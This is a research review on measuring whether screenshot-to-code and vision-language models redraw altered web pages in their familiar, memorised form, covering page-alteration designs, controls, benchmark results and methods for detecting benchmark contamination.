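Sun, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing What Is Actually There*, sorted answers into the three classes described above: correct, biased and other. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 78.3% on ordinary images to 46.7% on altered ones, where 51.3% of its answers were biased and 2.0% were other mistakes. Claude Sonnet 4 did about the same. Eight models gave the biased answer an average of 68.4% of the time for altered fashion logos and monograms, the closest match to a website's branding. These rates are probably higher than in normal use, because the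 prompts included a reminder of the usual fact before the question.

All of these models answered questions, whereas a screenshot-to-code model has to draw. Some evidence suggests that models also revert to the familiar version when they draw. When Vo and colleagues asked Gemini 2.0 Flash for an Audi with five circles in its logo, it often drew the usual four. *Are Text-to-Image Models Inductivist Turkeys?* (2026) tested 14 image generators and found that they did worse on scenes that contradict ordinary facts, and that open models dropped much more than closed ones. But a model that has to write code for each card or menu item separately may detect a change that it would miss in a quick count, so the rates above are a poor guide to what a website test would find.

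### Five changes to make to a web page

Web pages are easier to alter than photographs because the tester can edit the code and take a new screenshot. In *GUI-Perturbed*, Wang, Sikka and colleagues (2026) did this with archived copies of real pages to test models that click on page elements. They shuffled buttons, changed visual styles, shrank text and zoomed out to 70%. The same approach would suit testing screenshot-to-code models. Because a browser draws the altered page, the screenshot has no editing marks that might confuse the model.

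The table lists five alterations. Their sizes are suggested starting points, because they aren't based on measurements of what people notice on web pages.

| Alteration | Suggested size | Counts as a reversion if the model |
|---|---|---|
| Move the search box | At least a quarter of the screen's width or height | puts it back in its usual place |
| Reorder the menu | Move one item at least two places, in a menu of five or more | restores the usual order |
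| Change the number of cards in a row | Add or remove one, in a row of five or fewer | draws the usual number |
| Swap the brand colour | To a colour with a different name, such as red to green | uses the usual colour |
| Put another site's logo on the page | The same size as the original logo | draws the page's usual logo |

Each copy should contain only one alteration. With several at once, the page may stop looking like the familiar site, and one change may affect how the model draws another.

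A new colour should replace the old one everywhere on the page. If the tester recolours a single button and the rest of the page stays red, a model that paints the button red may only be matching it to the page. After a card is removed, the remaining cards should close up, because a visible gap may prompt the model to fill it. Rows should also be short, because models are more likely to miscount long ones, and a miscount is weak evidence about memory. In CounterCount, accuracy on altered images fell from 69% when the right answer was two to 20% when it was seven or more.

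The tester should also run the unaltered page. If the model misplaces the search box there too, its result on the altered page can't count as evidence. A third run can show the model only the altered part of the page, cropped from the screenshot. If the model copies the crop correctly but draws the familiar version when given the full page, it can read and draw the detail, so the rest of the page must have caused the change. In tests by Sun, Tu and colleagues, cropping or zooming in raised the scores of both closed models, by 4.5 points for GPT-5 and 11.8 for Claude Sonnet 4, but didn't reliably help the open ones.

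The tester has to count how often the model draws the familiar version of an altered page, because a fall in accuracy alone doesn't show that the model relied on memory. Altering pages can change individual results in both directions with almost no overall effect. When Wang, Sikka and colleagues shuffled and restyled pages, the model GTA1-7B went from right to wrong in 126 cases and from wrong to right in 118.

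Models may also "correct" a page on purpose. *A Survey of Image-to-Code Generation for Software Engineering* (2026) lists following a design system's conventions among the goals of the task, because consistent code is easier for a team to maintain. A developer might want a model to tidy an odd menu. The tester can check for this by adding an instruction to copy everything exactly, including anything unusual. If the reversions disappear, they were probably deliberate. If they remain, the cause is less certain, because similar instructions have had little effect when models answer questions about pictures. Telling models to rely only on the image raised accuracy by 1.87 points in Vo and colleagues' test, and warning them about altered images raised it by 4.3 points in CounterCount.

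### Making the change large enough to notice

An alteration is useful only if people can see it, because a model may miss a subtle one simply by failing to detect it. Vo and colleagues' study offers a way to check visibility. They gave 78 people a question, showed each of them a picture for a fixed time and then let them answer. For pictures of altered animals, accuracy was 50% after 0.2 seconds, 70% after half a second, 83% after one second and 94% after two. At 0.2 seconds, people gave the familiar answer about a third of the time, so they also revert to what they remember when they see a picture only briefly.

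For web pages, the tester could ask people "Where is the search box?" and then show them the altered screenshot for two seconds. The tester could reasonably keep an alteration if at least nine in ten people answer correctly, and otherwise make the alteration larger. Web pages are busier than pictures of animals, so some questions may need a longer look. *Pattern over Pixels* changes widths and font sizes by 10–20% and leaves out elements too small for a change to be reliably visible.

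People should see the page at the size the model gets, because many systems shrink large images before processing them. If a screenshot 4,200 pixels tall shrinks to 1,400, a 30-pixel icon becomes 10 pixels tall, and a change that was obvious in the browser may no longer be visible. Cropping to the first screen before the test avoids most of this shrinking.

The tester can also make the page harder to read. *RealGUINoise* (2026), a benchmark for models that operate software, includes pages with smaller text, unusual fonts and low-contrast colours. If the model falls back on prior knowledge when the picture is unclear, applying such changes in steps to the same altered page should raise the reversion rate. These changes should be kept out of the main test, which needs a clear picture.

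### Why the usual scores miss it

Suppose a page has 100 text blocks, and a model copies it perfectly except that it puts one moved menu item back in its familiar place, 40% of the page away from where the screenshot shows it. That block gets a position score of 0.6 and the others get 1, so the average is 0.996. The model loses 0.4 points out of 100 for misplacing the only block that matters to the test.

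Other changes may not affect the scores at all. Design2Code's colour score covers only text, so it doesn't change if the model paints a panel in the old brand colour. Screenshots are shrunk for CLIP, which reduces a button of 120 by 40 pixels on a screenshot 1,512 pixels square to about 18 by 6.

The tester should therefore score the altered detail directly. A script can open the model's page in a browser and read the order of the menu items, the number of cards, the position of the search box and the colour of the buttons. It can then sort most results into the three classes by comparing each value with the altered and familiar versions. A person should check the unclear cases and the logos.

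Using a judge model instead is risky. *ScreenProof* (2026) tested whether models can find faults in a screenshot without seeing the intended design, and frontier judges found only about 5% of icons that came from a different set. The task should be much easier if the judge is shown both versions of a detail and asked one specific question. But the judge may have learned the famous site as well as the tested model did, and it could then accept the familiar version for the same reason the model drew it.

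### One site's logo on another's layout

Swapping the logo differs from the other four changes because it combines two familiar sites on one page. Given a page with Amazon's layout and eBay's logo, the model may copy both as shown. It may also put Amazon's logo back, which is the reversion in the table. Or it may keep eBay's logo and make the layout more like eBay's, for example by adding a menu item that eBay has and the screenshot doesn't.

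The third result would be especially informative because nothing in the screenshot's layout suggests features of eBay, so they would have to come from what the model associates with the logo. The tester should write down these features before running the test, leaving out any that are common on shopping sites.

The control is the same page with an invented logo. If the model adds the same menu item to that page, the eBay logo didn't cause the addition. The test should also include the reverse swap, with Amazon's logo on eBay's layout, because the model may have memorized one site much better than the other.

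### Redesigns as a natural version of the test

One proposed test uses a well-known site's own redesign, so the tester doesn't have to edit the page. A model trained before the redesign may have memorized only the old version, and the tester gives it a screenshot of the new one. If parts of the old design appear in the output, they must have come from somewhere other than the screenshot.

1. Choose sites that changed their design after the model's training cutoff. If the change came earlier, the model may remember both versions, and they will pull it in different directions.
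2. Collect several archived copies of the old design. Large sites often show different versions to different visitors, so a detail should count only if it appears in most of the copies.
3. List the details that differ between the old and new designs, such as a menu item the company has dropped or a sidebar that has moved to the other side.
4. Give the model the current screenshot, with web access off, and sort each listed detail into the three classes.
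5. Look for the same old details in the model's copies of similar sites that never had them. This shows how often they turn up by chance.

When Twitter became X in 2023, the label on its button for publishing a message changed from "Tweet" to "Post". A model that writes "Tweet" when the screenshot clearly shows "Post" is relying on its memory of the old site. Today's models have probably trained on both versions, so this example would suit only an older model. Testing a current one requires a more recent redesign.

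The main advantage of using a site's real redesign is that it looks finished, whereas an edited page might look odd enough for the model to treat the edit as a mistake and correct it. The drawback is that the owner changes many things at once. Wang, Sikka and colleagues make this point about tests on live websites, where nobody can trace a failure to a particular change. A lower overall score on the new design therefore doesn't show that the model relied on memory, since the new page may just be harder to copy. A specific old detail that reappears is stronger evidence, because the tester can point to the archived page that contains it.

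## Telling memory of one site from habits about all web pages

If a tester widens one of four equal cards in a screenshot of a famous page and the model draws all four the same width, the error may come from memory of that site or from a habit of making cards equally wide on any page. The reversion rate counts both cases the same way.

The best evidence on such corrections comes from Pattern2Code, the benchmark that *Pattern over Pixels* introduces. Models tested on it usually evened out an irregular row. But most of the benchmark's pages are probably obscure, and the models had a strong reason, unrelated to memory, to even out the row.

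### One odd element in a regular group

The researchers started with Design2Code's 484 pages. They kept only those with a clear repeated structure, such as a stack of cards, and dropped pages dominated by the blue boxes that replace photographs. This left 30 pages, including blogs, company sites, forums and directories.

On each page, the researchers chose one group of cards and one group of short texts, such as menu items. They set every card's width and every text's font size to 100%, then made each altered version by changing the first, middle or last element of one group to 80%, 90%, 110% or 120%. Two groups, three positions and four sizes gave 24 versions of each page, or 720 in total. They took two screenshots of each version, one clean and one with eight small opaque rectangles scattered over it, for a total of 1,440.

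The models received the screenshot and the group's HTML with the changed value blanked out, and only had to fill in the blank with a percentage divisible by ten, not rebuild the page. An answer of 100% counted as a reversion. The researchers ran five models once on each screenshot in March 2026. The table gives the results for the clean screenshots.

| Model | Cards, correct | Cards, reverted | Text, correct | Text, reverted |
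|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex-5.3 | 68.61% | 26.39% | 13.89% | 70.56% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 14.44% | 81.94% | 0.83% | 96.11% |
| ChatGPT-5.3 | 8.33% | 69.44% | 10.28% | 66.94% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8.06% | 83.33% | 8.89% | 79.44% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 6.39% | 87.78% | 5.56% | 88.06% |
| Average | 21.17% | 69.78% | 7.89% | 80.22% |

In nearly nine out of ten mistakes, the model answered 100%. On cards, Codex-5.3 did so much better than the other four models that it distorts the average. Those four were right 9.3% and reverted 80.6% of the time. Skill at coding doesn't explain the lead, because the researchers also class Opus 4.6 as a coding model, and it had the highest reversion rate on cards. Codex-5.3 also lost most of its advantage on text.

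All five models now have successors, so the rates may be out of date. The rates are also less precise than the number of screenshots suggests, because the 360 clean screenshots of each kind come from only 30 pages.

### Fainter changes, more reversions

The models reverted more often when the change was harder to see. The table shows the average reversion rate for each size.

| Size of the changed element | Cards | Text |
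|---|---|---|
| 80% | 50.7% | 69.8% |
| 90% | 69.3% | 88.2% |
| 110% | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| 120% | 76.9% | 75.6% |

Enlarging a card caused more reversions than shrinking it. Opus 4.6 reverted 71.1% of cards at 80% width, but 96.7% at both 110% and 120%. Position had a smaller effect. The average reversion rate was 61.67% for a card in the middle of its group, where it has a normal card on each side for comparison, and 73.83% for a card at either end. The scattered rectangles raised the reversion rate by 4.11 points on cards and 1.84 on text. Gemini 3 Flash was the most affected, with its rate on cards rising from 81.94% to 91.39%.

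Some of these reversions may be failures to detect the change. Enlarging 16-pixel text by 10%, for example, adds only 1.6 pixels. The researchers excluded elements that seemed too small, but they didn't test whether people could spot the remaining changes. If a model can't detect an element's size from the screenshot, 100% is a sensible guess, since all the neighbouring elements are at 100%.

### Measuring 118% and answering 100%

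Other reversions happened after the model had noticed the change. Sonnet 4.6 looked at a forum page with one card wider than the rest. It estimated the card's width at about 118%, rounded this to 120%, and then decided that "100% seems most consistent with the pattern". Opus 4.6 correctly described another card as about 80% of the full width, but also answered 100%.

To find out how common this is, the researchers collected all 237 reversions that came with a written explanation. A language model sorted the explanations into three types, and its labels matched a person's on 29 of 30 samples.

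| What the explanation contains | Sonnet 4.6 (192) | Opus 4.6 (22) | Gemini 3 Flash (23) | All (237) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the code, with nothing about the picture | 26.0% | 13.6% | 39.1% | 26.2% |
| A claim that the element looks like its neighbours | 61.5% | 40.9% | 56.5% | 59.1% |
| A remark that it looks different, then 100% anyway | 12.5% | 45.5% | 4.3% | 14.8% |

Noticing the change and then overruling it was therefore the least common type. The striking figure for Opus 4.6 is based on only ten responses. These three models reverted about 3,800 times across all the screenshots, so the explanations cover about 6% of cases, mostly from Sonnet 4.6. A written explanation also may not match what produced the answer.

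The two OpenAI models' reasoning was hidden, but its length was available. ChatGPT-5.3 answered 806 of the 1,440 questions without any reasoning, and 93.2% of those answers were reversions. The rate was 40.8% when it used about 64 tokens of reasoning and 39.7% when it used about 149. Codex-5.3's rate fell from 78.1% in its shortest responses to roughly 40% in longer ones, and it did not fall further in the longest.

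More reasoning may help a model notice the odd element, but noticing it may also lead the model to reason longer, since the models chose how long to reason. Fewer reversions didn't always mean more correct answers. Even with reasoning, ChatGPT-5.3 was right only 21.3% of the time, and more than a third of its answers were wrong in some way other than reverting.

### The familiar answer was in the prompt

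The HTML given to the models listed the neighbouring elements' values, which were all 100%. A model could get the familiar answer by copying the line above, even if it had never seen the site. The instructions may also have made this answer more likely. The stated goal was to "recreate" the group, for example "the four stacked information cards", which a model could take as a request for four matching cards.

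The answer probably didn't come from memory of the site's code. The researchers had standardised the values themselves, so a model recalling the original code would have recalled whatever the site's developer wrote, which might not have been 100%. A model could still have remembered that the cards looked equal, but the results can be explained without that.

Models do copy numbers from a prompt even when a picture contradicts them. In *Mechanisms of Prompt-Induced Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (2026), researchers asked three open models to describe, for example, four waterlilies in a picture of three. They used only pictures whose objects the model had counted correctly when asked directly. When a picture had more than four objects, the models repeated the wrong number up to 80–90% of the time.

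The researchers then disabled between three and ten attention heads in each model. Attention heads are small components that carry information from one part of the input to another. Across all the pictures, the share of answers that repeated the wrong number fell from 42–64% to 1–10%, while ordinary counting hardly changed. Copying from the prompt therefore caused most of these errors. The comparison with Pattern2Code isn't exact, because its HTML makes no false statement about the blank element. But a tester with an open screenshot-to-code model could disable such heads and see how many reversions remain.

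Barua, Mahowald and Rudman (2026), in *Vision-Language Models Integrate Conflicting Evidence Like Biased Bayesian Observers*, offer a way to separate the influences. They gave four small open models a text and a picture that supported different answers, then made one or both harder to read. For Pattern2Code, where the code supports 100% and the screenshot supports the altered value, their formula would be

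$$\log\frac{P(\text{100\%})}{P(\text{value shown})}=\beta_T e_T+\beta_V e_V+\pi_0$$

Here $e_T$ is how strongly the code by itself favours 100%, and $e_V$ is the same measure for the screenshot. $e_V$ is negative when the change is visible. The weights $\beta_T$ and $\beta_V$ show how much the model relies on the code and the screenshot when it has both, and $\pi_0$ is the model's preference when it has neither.

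Barua and colleagues measured $e_T$, $e_V$ and $\pi_0$ by giving the models only the text, only the picture, or just the question. They estimated the weights from cases in which at most one source was degraded, then predicted the answers when both were degraded. The formula accounted for 80–86% of the variation for three models and 69% for the fourth. Blurring the picture moved answers towards the text, just as fainter changes and scattered rectangles increased reversions in Pattern2Code. A model can therefore follow the code more often because the picture is less informative, even if it gives the code no more weight.

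In this formula, $\pi_0$ includes both memory of the site and web-design habits. Pattern2Code can't separate either from the effect of the code, because every prompt included the code.

Removing the code wouldn't remove all the context, since the neighbouring cards are also visible in the screenshot. In the invented grids that Vo and colleagues used, models could get an expected answer only from the visible context, and 56% of their wrong answers fitted the neighbouring cells. This is limited evidence that context caused the errors, because the odd cell always differed from the expected number by one, so a model that miscounted by one in a random direction would give the expected number half the time.

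Pattern2Code also had no unaltered pages. On this benchmark, 100% is never correct, while on ordinary pages with a regular row it nearly always is. A model that tended to see differences everywhere might do well on it but reproduce normal pages incorrectly. Running the unaltered versions would have revealed this problem.

The fill-in task may also poorly predict what a model does when it writes a whole page. A developer normally sets the width of every card in a row with one CSS rule, and a model is likely to do the same. A card with a different width needs an extra rule, so a model could make all the widths equal because that is the usual way to write the code. On the other hand, a model that writes the page from the screenshot has no neighbouring values to copy.

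### Clicking where the button used to be

GUI-Perturbed leaves the same question open for the position of page elements. Wang and colleagues tested three 7-billion-parameter models, all from Qwen2.5-VL-7B. They gave each model a screenshot and an instruction such as "Click on 'Submit' button", and the model returned a point on the screen. Each model did 390 such steps on the normal pages and repeated them on the altered versions.

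Zooming out to 70% lowered accuracy by 3 to 8 percentage points, depending on the model and the type of instruction. The drop was statistically significant in 9 of 12 comparisons. In total, 485 answers went from right to wrong and 241 from wrong to right. Restyling the page lowered accuracy significantly in only one of 12 comparisons, and shrinking the text did so in none.

After the zoom, models sometimes clicked on whatever was now in the target's old position. Wang and colleagues conclude that the models had memorised positions. The models saw only the zoomed page, so if the old position did influence the click, they must have learned it in training. They could have memorised that site, or learned a habit such as looking for the search box at the top right of any page.

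A miss could also land on the target's old position by accident. Wang and colleagues don't report how often misses landed there. At 70% zoom a target has about half its former area, so an imprecise model will miss more often, and some of those misses will fall on the old position. A tester could check this by comparing the number of misses inside the target's old outline with the number inside an outline of the same size, at the same distance on the opposite side of the target.

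The models had much more trouble with spatial language. When the instruction described the target by its position, as in "Click on the button above 'Email'", accuracy on the normal pages fell from 93% to 66% for GTA1, from 87% to 45% for Qwen2.5-VL and from 91% to 35% for UI-TARS-1.5. These failures need not involve memory, since the models may have misunderstood the layout.

These results are only weak evidence about page reconstruction. Copying a page requires the size, colour and order of every element, whereas a click requires only one point. The three models are also small and closely related. The nearest equivalent in reconstruction would be a model that is shown a page at 70% zoom but writes its text at 16 pixels, the usual browser default. The model would be reverting to a habit, since 16-pixel text is normal on many sites.

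### How alike models' own designs are

Models' habits are easier to observe when there is no picture to copy. In *Design Creativity Bench*, Rusia, Bhole and colleagues (2026) asked 15 recent models to design pages from written briefs that left the layout and style open. Each of the 80 tasks had two briefs with the same goal but different subject matter, such as settings pages for two unrelated products, so each model made 160 designs.

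The researchers scored the difference between two designs from 0 to 1. Their method divides each page into sections, pairs similar sections and compares them with image encoders trained to ignore changes in wording, icons and spacing. It scores the colours separately. On 100 pairs of designs that people had labelled, it scored a distinct pair higher than a similar one 85% of the time.

| Designs compared | Models | Human designers |
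|---|---|---|
| Same brief, different models (or a person and a model) | 0.592 | 0.764 |
| Same goal, different subject | 0.581 | 0.902 |

Two models from different companies thus produced more similar pages than a person and a model did. A single model also changed its design little when the subject changed. Its pages for two unrelated tasks differed by 0.811 on average, so the limits of the scoring method alone don't explain the low figure of 0.581. Every model met more than 90% of the briefs' requirements, so the similarity didn't come from failing the task.

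The human figures are less reliable. The designers adapted published designs. Several people took part, so the score of 0.902 may come from comparing the work of two different people, and one designer working alone might repeat more. The researchers didn't try prompts that ask for variety. They all work for Kombai, a company that sells AI tools for interface design.

For memory tests, the differences between models matter more than the comparison with people. GPT-6 Astra's designs were the least like other models' (0.646) and changed the least between subjects (0.472), so it seems to have a strong style of its own. Across the 15 models, the two scores were unrelated. A tester therefore has to measure each model's habits separately, and can't use one model's corrections on unknown pages as the baseline for another.

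These habits may also be spreading to the web. *Interrogating Design Homogenization in Web Vibe Coding* (2026) examines where sameness can arise when people build sites by describing them to tools such as Lovable or ChatGPT Canvas, and why people without design training accept the defaults. A new site made this way will fit the model's habits unusually well, so it may be a poor substitute for a famous site that a professional team designed.

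*Design Creativity Bench* shows that models have strong preferences about pages, but it has no screenshot to contradict those preferences, so it can't show that they override a picture. Pattern2Code shows that models override a picture but doesn't identify the cause. Showing both that this happens and why requires making the same alteration to pages the model knows and pages it doesn't.

### The same edits on famous and unknown pages

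Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) included a control of this kind in *Do VLMs Perceive or Recall?*, a study of 27 classic optical illusions, such as two equal circles that look unequal because of the circles around them. They altered each picture so that the well-known answer became wrong, for instance by making the two circles actually differ in size. Then they made the same change in a matched picture without the surrounding circles, which no longer looks like the famous illusion.

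GPT-5's accuracy fell 87.27 points on the illusions, from 91.72% to 4.45%, and 44.31 points on the matched pictures, from 96.55% to 52.24%. So a drop about half as large occurred even without the familiar pattern, and a tester who had used only the illusions would have blamed memory for the whole 87.27-point drop. The Qwen models lost more on the matched pictures than on the illusions, which Sun and colleagues take as a sign of weak vision rather than recall. The control is imperfect because removing the surrounding circles also simplifies the picture.

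For web pages, the tester would make the same edit to a famous page and a matched unknown page, then test the model on each with and without the neighbouring elements' code. The table lists what could make a model revert the edit in each case.

| Page | With the neighbours' code | Screenshot only |
|---|---|---|
| Famous | Code, visible neighbours, habits, site memory | Visible neighbours, habits, site memory |
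| Unknown | Code, visible neighbours, habits | Visible neighbours, habits |

If $R$ is the reversion rate, the estimate of the effect of site memory is

$$R_{\text{famous, screenshot only}}-R_{\text{unknown, screenshot only}}$$

On the unknown pages, the difference between the two columns measures the code's influence. Comparing famous and unknown pages only with the code present could hide the effect of memory, because the code may already bring the reversion rate close to its maximum. In the formula from Barua and colleagues, influences add up on a logarithmic scale, so an influence that raises the reversion rate from 50% to 73% would raise a rate of 95% only to 98%. Opus 4.6 already reverted about 88% of the time in Pattern2Code, on pages it may not have known at all.

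The two pages have to match closely. In Pattern2Code, the average reversion rate on cards varied by more than 30 points with the size of the change and by 12 points with its position. If the edits on the famous pages were slightly fainter, a higher reversion rate there could be mistaken for memory. The edited elements should therefore have the same size, place in the group and number of neighbours on both pages. The tester should also run both pages unaltered, and count each page, not each screenshot, as one observation.

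A tester can create a closely matched control by disguising the famous page. The tester keeps the layout but replaces the name, logo, colours, text and photographs with invented ones, so the edited row has exactly the same geometry on both pages. The model may still recognise the layout, in which case the test would underestimate how much it uses its memory of the site. Real unknown pages avoid that risk but never match as well. If both kinds of control give a similar estimate, the tester can be more confident in it.

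Showing the model only a crop of the altered row, as suggested earlier, is an easier control to run. But a crop also enlarges the row relative to the image, which makes the change easier to see. Bao and colleagues cropped both their edited and unedited photographs to check for side effects, and a web test should crop an unknown page in the same way.

Like the control, the choice of detail can help separate memory of one site from general habits. Equal widths are a poor choice, because nearly every site has them. A brand colour is better, since a model has no usual colour to restore on a site it doesn't know. Menu order is in between, because many sites put "Home" first and "Contact" last, but no general habit gives the order of five product names. When Bao and colleagues replaced a famous person's face in a photograph and asked who was in the picture, Kimi-K3 still gave the original person's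 name in 62.1% of its responses. The name could only have come from knowledge of that photograph or its subject.

The tester can also separate memory from habit by making an irregular page regular. Suppose a famous site has always had one card twice as wide as the others, and the tester makes all the cards the same width. The screenshot, the visible neighbouring cards and the model's habits then all point to equal cards, as does the code if the prompt includes it. If the model still draws the wide card, memory of the site is almost the only explanation. The test can confirm site memory but can't rule it out, because a model that draws equal cards may still remember the wide one. It also works only on the few sites that have such a feature.

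## Checking the detection methods on models known to be contaminated

When a detector finds no sign of memorization, either the model doesn't remember the pages or the detector is too weak to show that it does. Researchers can't tell which by testing commercial models, because outsiders don't know what those models were trained on. They therefore try the detector first on a model whose training data they control. They usually train an open model on the benchmark itself, including the answers. The detector should flag this contaminated model but not the original.

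Testing a detector only on text that a model has trained on can't show whether it also raises false alarms. Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert (2026), in *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing*, tried three detectors on 25 language models and got the right verdict in 201 of 335 cases. One of the detectors, CoDeC, measures whether a model becomes less confident about a text after reading another example from the same dataset. In an experiment with the open Pythia models, CoDeC reported contamination in all 32 cases, although the models had trained on the text in only 16 of them.

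### Changing the picture so that the old answer is wrong

*Contamination Detection for VLMs Using Multi-Modal Semantic Perturbations* (Park, Cai and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to detect contamination in models that answer multiple-choice questions about pictures. The method changes the picture so that a memorised answer becomes wrong, much as altering a web page does.

1. The researchers pick one of the wrong options at random and make it the new right answer. In one example, the speed limit on a road sign has to change from 35 to 45.
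2. GPT-4o gets the picture, the question, the old answer and the new one. It writes a detailed caption for a picture in which the new answer is right.
3. An image generator draws a picture from the caption. An add-on, ControlNet, makes it follow the outlines of the original, so the composition stays much the same.
4. Reviewers discard any picture that leaves the question without one clear answer. They ignore how good the picture looks.
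5. The model answers both versions of every remaining question. If it scores lower on the altered version, the researchers count it as contaminated.

The caption needs the most care. When GPT-4o's prompt left out the old answer, the new pictures more often lacked the object the question was about, and even uncontaminated models did badly. The reviewers kept only 440 of the 765 questions in RealWorldQA, a benchmark of questions about photographs, and 495 of the 1,500 in MMStar.

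Park and colleagues contaminated two open models, LLaVA-v1.5-7B and Qwen2-VL-7B, by training them on a whole benchmark one, two or three times. They used both standard fine-tuning, which changes the model's own weights, and LoRA, which needs less computing power and trains a small set of added weights. The table gives the MMStar results.

| Model | Passes over the test | Original | Altered | Change |
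|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA, clean | 0 | 37.78 | 69.29 | +31.51 |
| LLaVA, LoRA | 1 | 52.53 | 44.24 | −8.29 |
| LLaVA, LoRA | 3 | 54.34 | 38.18 | −16.16 |
| LLaVA, standard | 1 | 41.82 | 33.33 | −8.49 |
| LLaVA, standard | 3 | 50.71 | 36.97 | −13.74 |
| Qwen2-VL, clean | 0 | 62.02 | 78.18 | +16.16 |
| Qwen2-VL, LoRA | 1 | 78.38 | 71.31 | −7.07 |
| Qwen2-VL, LoRA | 3 | 95.96 | 63.64 | −32.32 |
| Qwen2-VL, standard | 1 | 89.90 | 60.40 | −29.50 |
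| Qwen2-VL, standard | 3 | 98.99 | 55.96 | −43.03 |

Both clean models did better on the altered questions, and every contaminated model did worse, including those with two passes. (The paper's appendix lists the same Qwen2-VL figures under models trained on a mixture of six benchmarks. For training on MMStar alone it gives slightly different ones, with a drop of 48 points instead of 43, so one table is probably mislabelled. All the contaminated models fall in both.)

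The clean models improved partly because redrawing often made the important detail clearer. In one case, a small, barely legible traffic sign became large and easy to read. This helps the method, because a drop in score is then unlikely to come from harder questions. But on RealWorldQA, the clean Qwen2-VL gained only 0.91 points, or four questions out of 440, so a clean model with slightly worse luck would have failed the test.

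A reversion rate would show whether the contaminated models gave the old answers from memory or whether training on a small set of questions had made them worse at reading pictures in general.

Another experiment rules out flaws in the generated pictures as the main cause. NaturalBench contains pairs of real photographs, and Park and colleagues trained LLaVA on one photograph from each pair. The contaminated models scored up to 46 points lower on the other photographs. The clean model scored about the same on both, 65.6 and 65.9.

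### Practicality, reliability and consistency

Park and colleagues set three requirements for a detector:

- Practicality means that it needs only the model's answers, and no clean version of the model for comparison.
- Reliability means that it works however the developer fine-tuned the model.
- Consistency means that the signal gets stronger the more often the model has seen the test.

They then tried older methods on the same contaminated models. Text-only testing, the approach behind MMStar's own leakage measure, flags a model that scores higher without the pictures than it did before training. After two passes of standard fine-tuning on MMStar, LLaVA's text-only score was 7.48 points above the clean model's. After three passes it was 10.70 points below, at 8.69%, so the test would have missed the version that had seen the questions most often. Random guessing among four options would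 give 25%, so the model had probably stopped giving usable answers.

Option rotation repeats each question with the options in different positions and counts it as correct only if the model is right every time. A model that has memorised "the answer is B" should lose many points. The clean LLaVA lost 11.72 points on MMStar, but the LoRA version with two passes lost only 5.05, so it appeared less contaminated than the clean model. The version with three passes gained 1.22 points. A stricter rule shouldn't raise a score, so the two runs probably differed in some other way.

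In the choice confusion method, the tester replaces the wrong options with right answers to unrelated questions. This makes the test much easier, so only a model that relies on memory should fail to improve. On MMStar, the clean LLaVA gained 34.14 points. All six contaminated versions also gained, by 1.01 to 21.01 points, so checking for a drop in score missed all of them.

That failure results partly from the first requirement. Anyone with the clean LLaVA for comparison would have seen that all six gained much less than it did. Park and colleagues' own method also relies partly on clean models, because they used them to confirm that the altered questions were no harder. A closed model has no clean version, but a tester can still run several other models on the altered questions to check their difficulty.

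The method doesn't strictly meet the third requirement. When the researchers trained all of Qwen2-VL's weights on RealWorldQA, the drop was 35.68 points after one pass, 32.27 after two and 47.05 after three. The drop generally grew with more passes, but a tester can't tell from its size how often a model has seen the test.

### MM-Detect

Song, Lai and colleagues (2024), in *Both Text and Images Leaked!*, had more success with reordering the options. Their framework, MM-Detect, has two tests. For multiple-choice questions, it moves the right answer to a different position. For picture captions, it shows the model the picture and asks it to fill in a hidden keyword. It then repeats this with the caption machine-translated into Chinese and back, which changes the wording but keeps most of the meaning. In both tests, a lower score on the changed version is the sign of contamination.

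The researchers tested the detection methods by retraining LLaVA-1.5-7B with leaked test items placed early, midway or late in its instruction data. With 1,340 test questions from ScienceQA in the data, its score on them rose from 61.4% to between 69.4% and 71.5%. Moving the answers lowered the contaminated models' scores by 2.1 to 3.4 points but did not lower the clean model's. With 1,000 leaked items from NoCaps, a caption benchmark, changing the captions lowered the contaminated models' scores by 3.4 to 6.1 points, compared with 0.9 for the clean model. Leaking only 10% or 50% of the items produced smaller drops.

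Song and colleagues used these results to set thresholds, which they applied to twelve models. On multiple-choice questions, a drop of 0.2 points counts as minor leakage, 1.6 as partial and 2.9 as severe. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the largest drop on these benchmarks, 5.3 points on ScienceQA's training questions.

The thresholds are too fine for tests of this size. On a 1,340-question test, 0.2 points is fewer than three questions. One open model, Yi-VL-6B, gained 5.2 points on MMStar when the options moved. Contamination can't explain a gain, so the order of the options alone seems able to shift a score by several points. The method also barely detected a known case of contamination. InternVL2's developers included ScienceQA in its fine-tuning data, yet moving the answers lowered its score by only 0.3 points on the training questions and raised it on the test questions.

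### Where the two studies disagree

Park and colleagues rate MM-Detect as failing all three requirements, while Song and colleagues present it as effective and sensitive. (Park and colleagues describe it as masking images, but the published version masks words in captions, so they may have tested something slightly different.)

Part of the disagreement probably comes from what a model remembers. Reordering the options makes a memorised letter wrong, but a model that remembers the answer's wording can still find it. In Song and colleagues' ScienceQA experiment, leakage raised the average score by 9.0 points on the original questions and by 5.9 on the reordered ones. About two-thirds of the advantage therefore remained after reordering, either because the models remembered the wording or because they had learned something about the subject. Redrawing the picture makes the old answer wrong,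 whether the model remembers its letter or its wording. For a web page, this is a reason to prefer edits that contradict the remembered version, such as a new menu order, to superficial changes such as rewording the prompt.

They also disagree about which models are clean. Park and colleagues use LLaVA-1.5 as the clean reference on MMStar. Song and colleagues gave MMStar questions without pictures to Llama 2, which they list as LLaVA's language component, and told it to say so if it didn't know. It answered 25.6% correctly, which they take as a sign that some of the questions' text was in its training data. That score alone is weak evidence, since guessing on every question would give about the same. But in a trial with 1,000 of the questions, the model declined roughly a quarter and got about a third of the rest right, which is better than guessing.

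### From fine-tuning to pretraining

The contaminated models in both studies were small, mostly with 7 billion parameters, and were trained on the test items during fine-tuning. In Park and colleagues' main experiments, those items were also the last data the models were trained on. A commercial model is more likely to have been trained on a web page during pretraining, along with trillions of words of other text.

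Park and colleagues couldn't afford to repeat pretraining. Their closest approximation was to mix RealWorldQA into LLaVA's 665,000 instruction examples and train on everything once. The model scored 51.82% on the original questions and 50.00% on the altered ones. They count this as a detection, but the difference is only eight questions out of 440. If the model got just one version right for a fifth of the questions, the standard error of that difference would be about nine questions. The leak also didn't raise the score on the original questions, since the clean model scored 52.05% on them.

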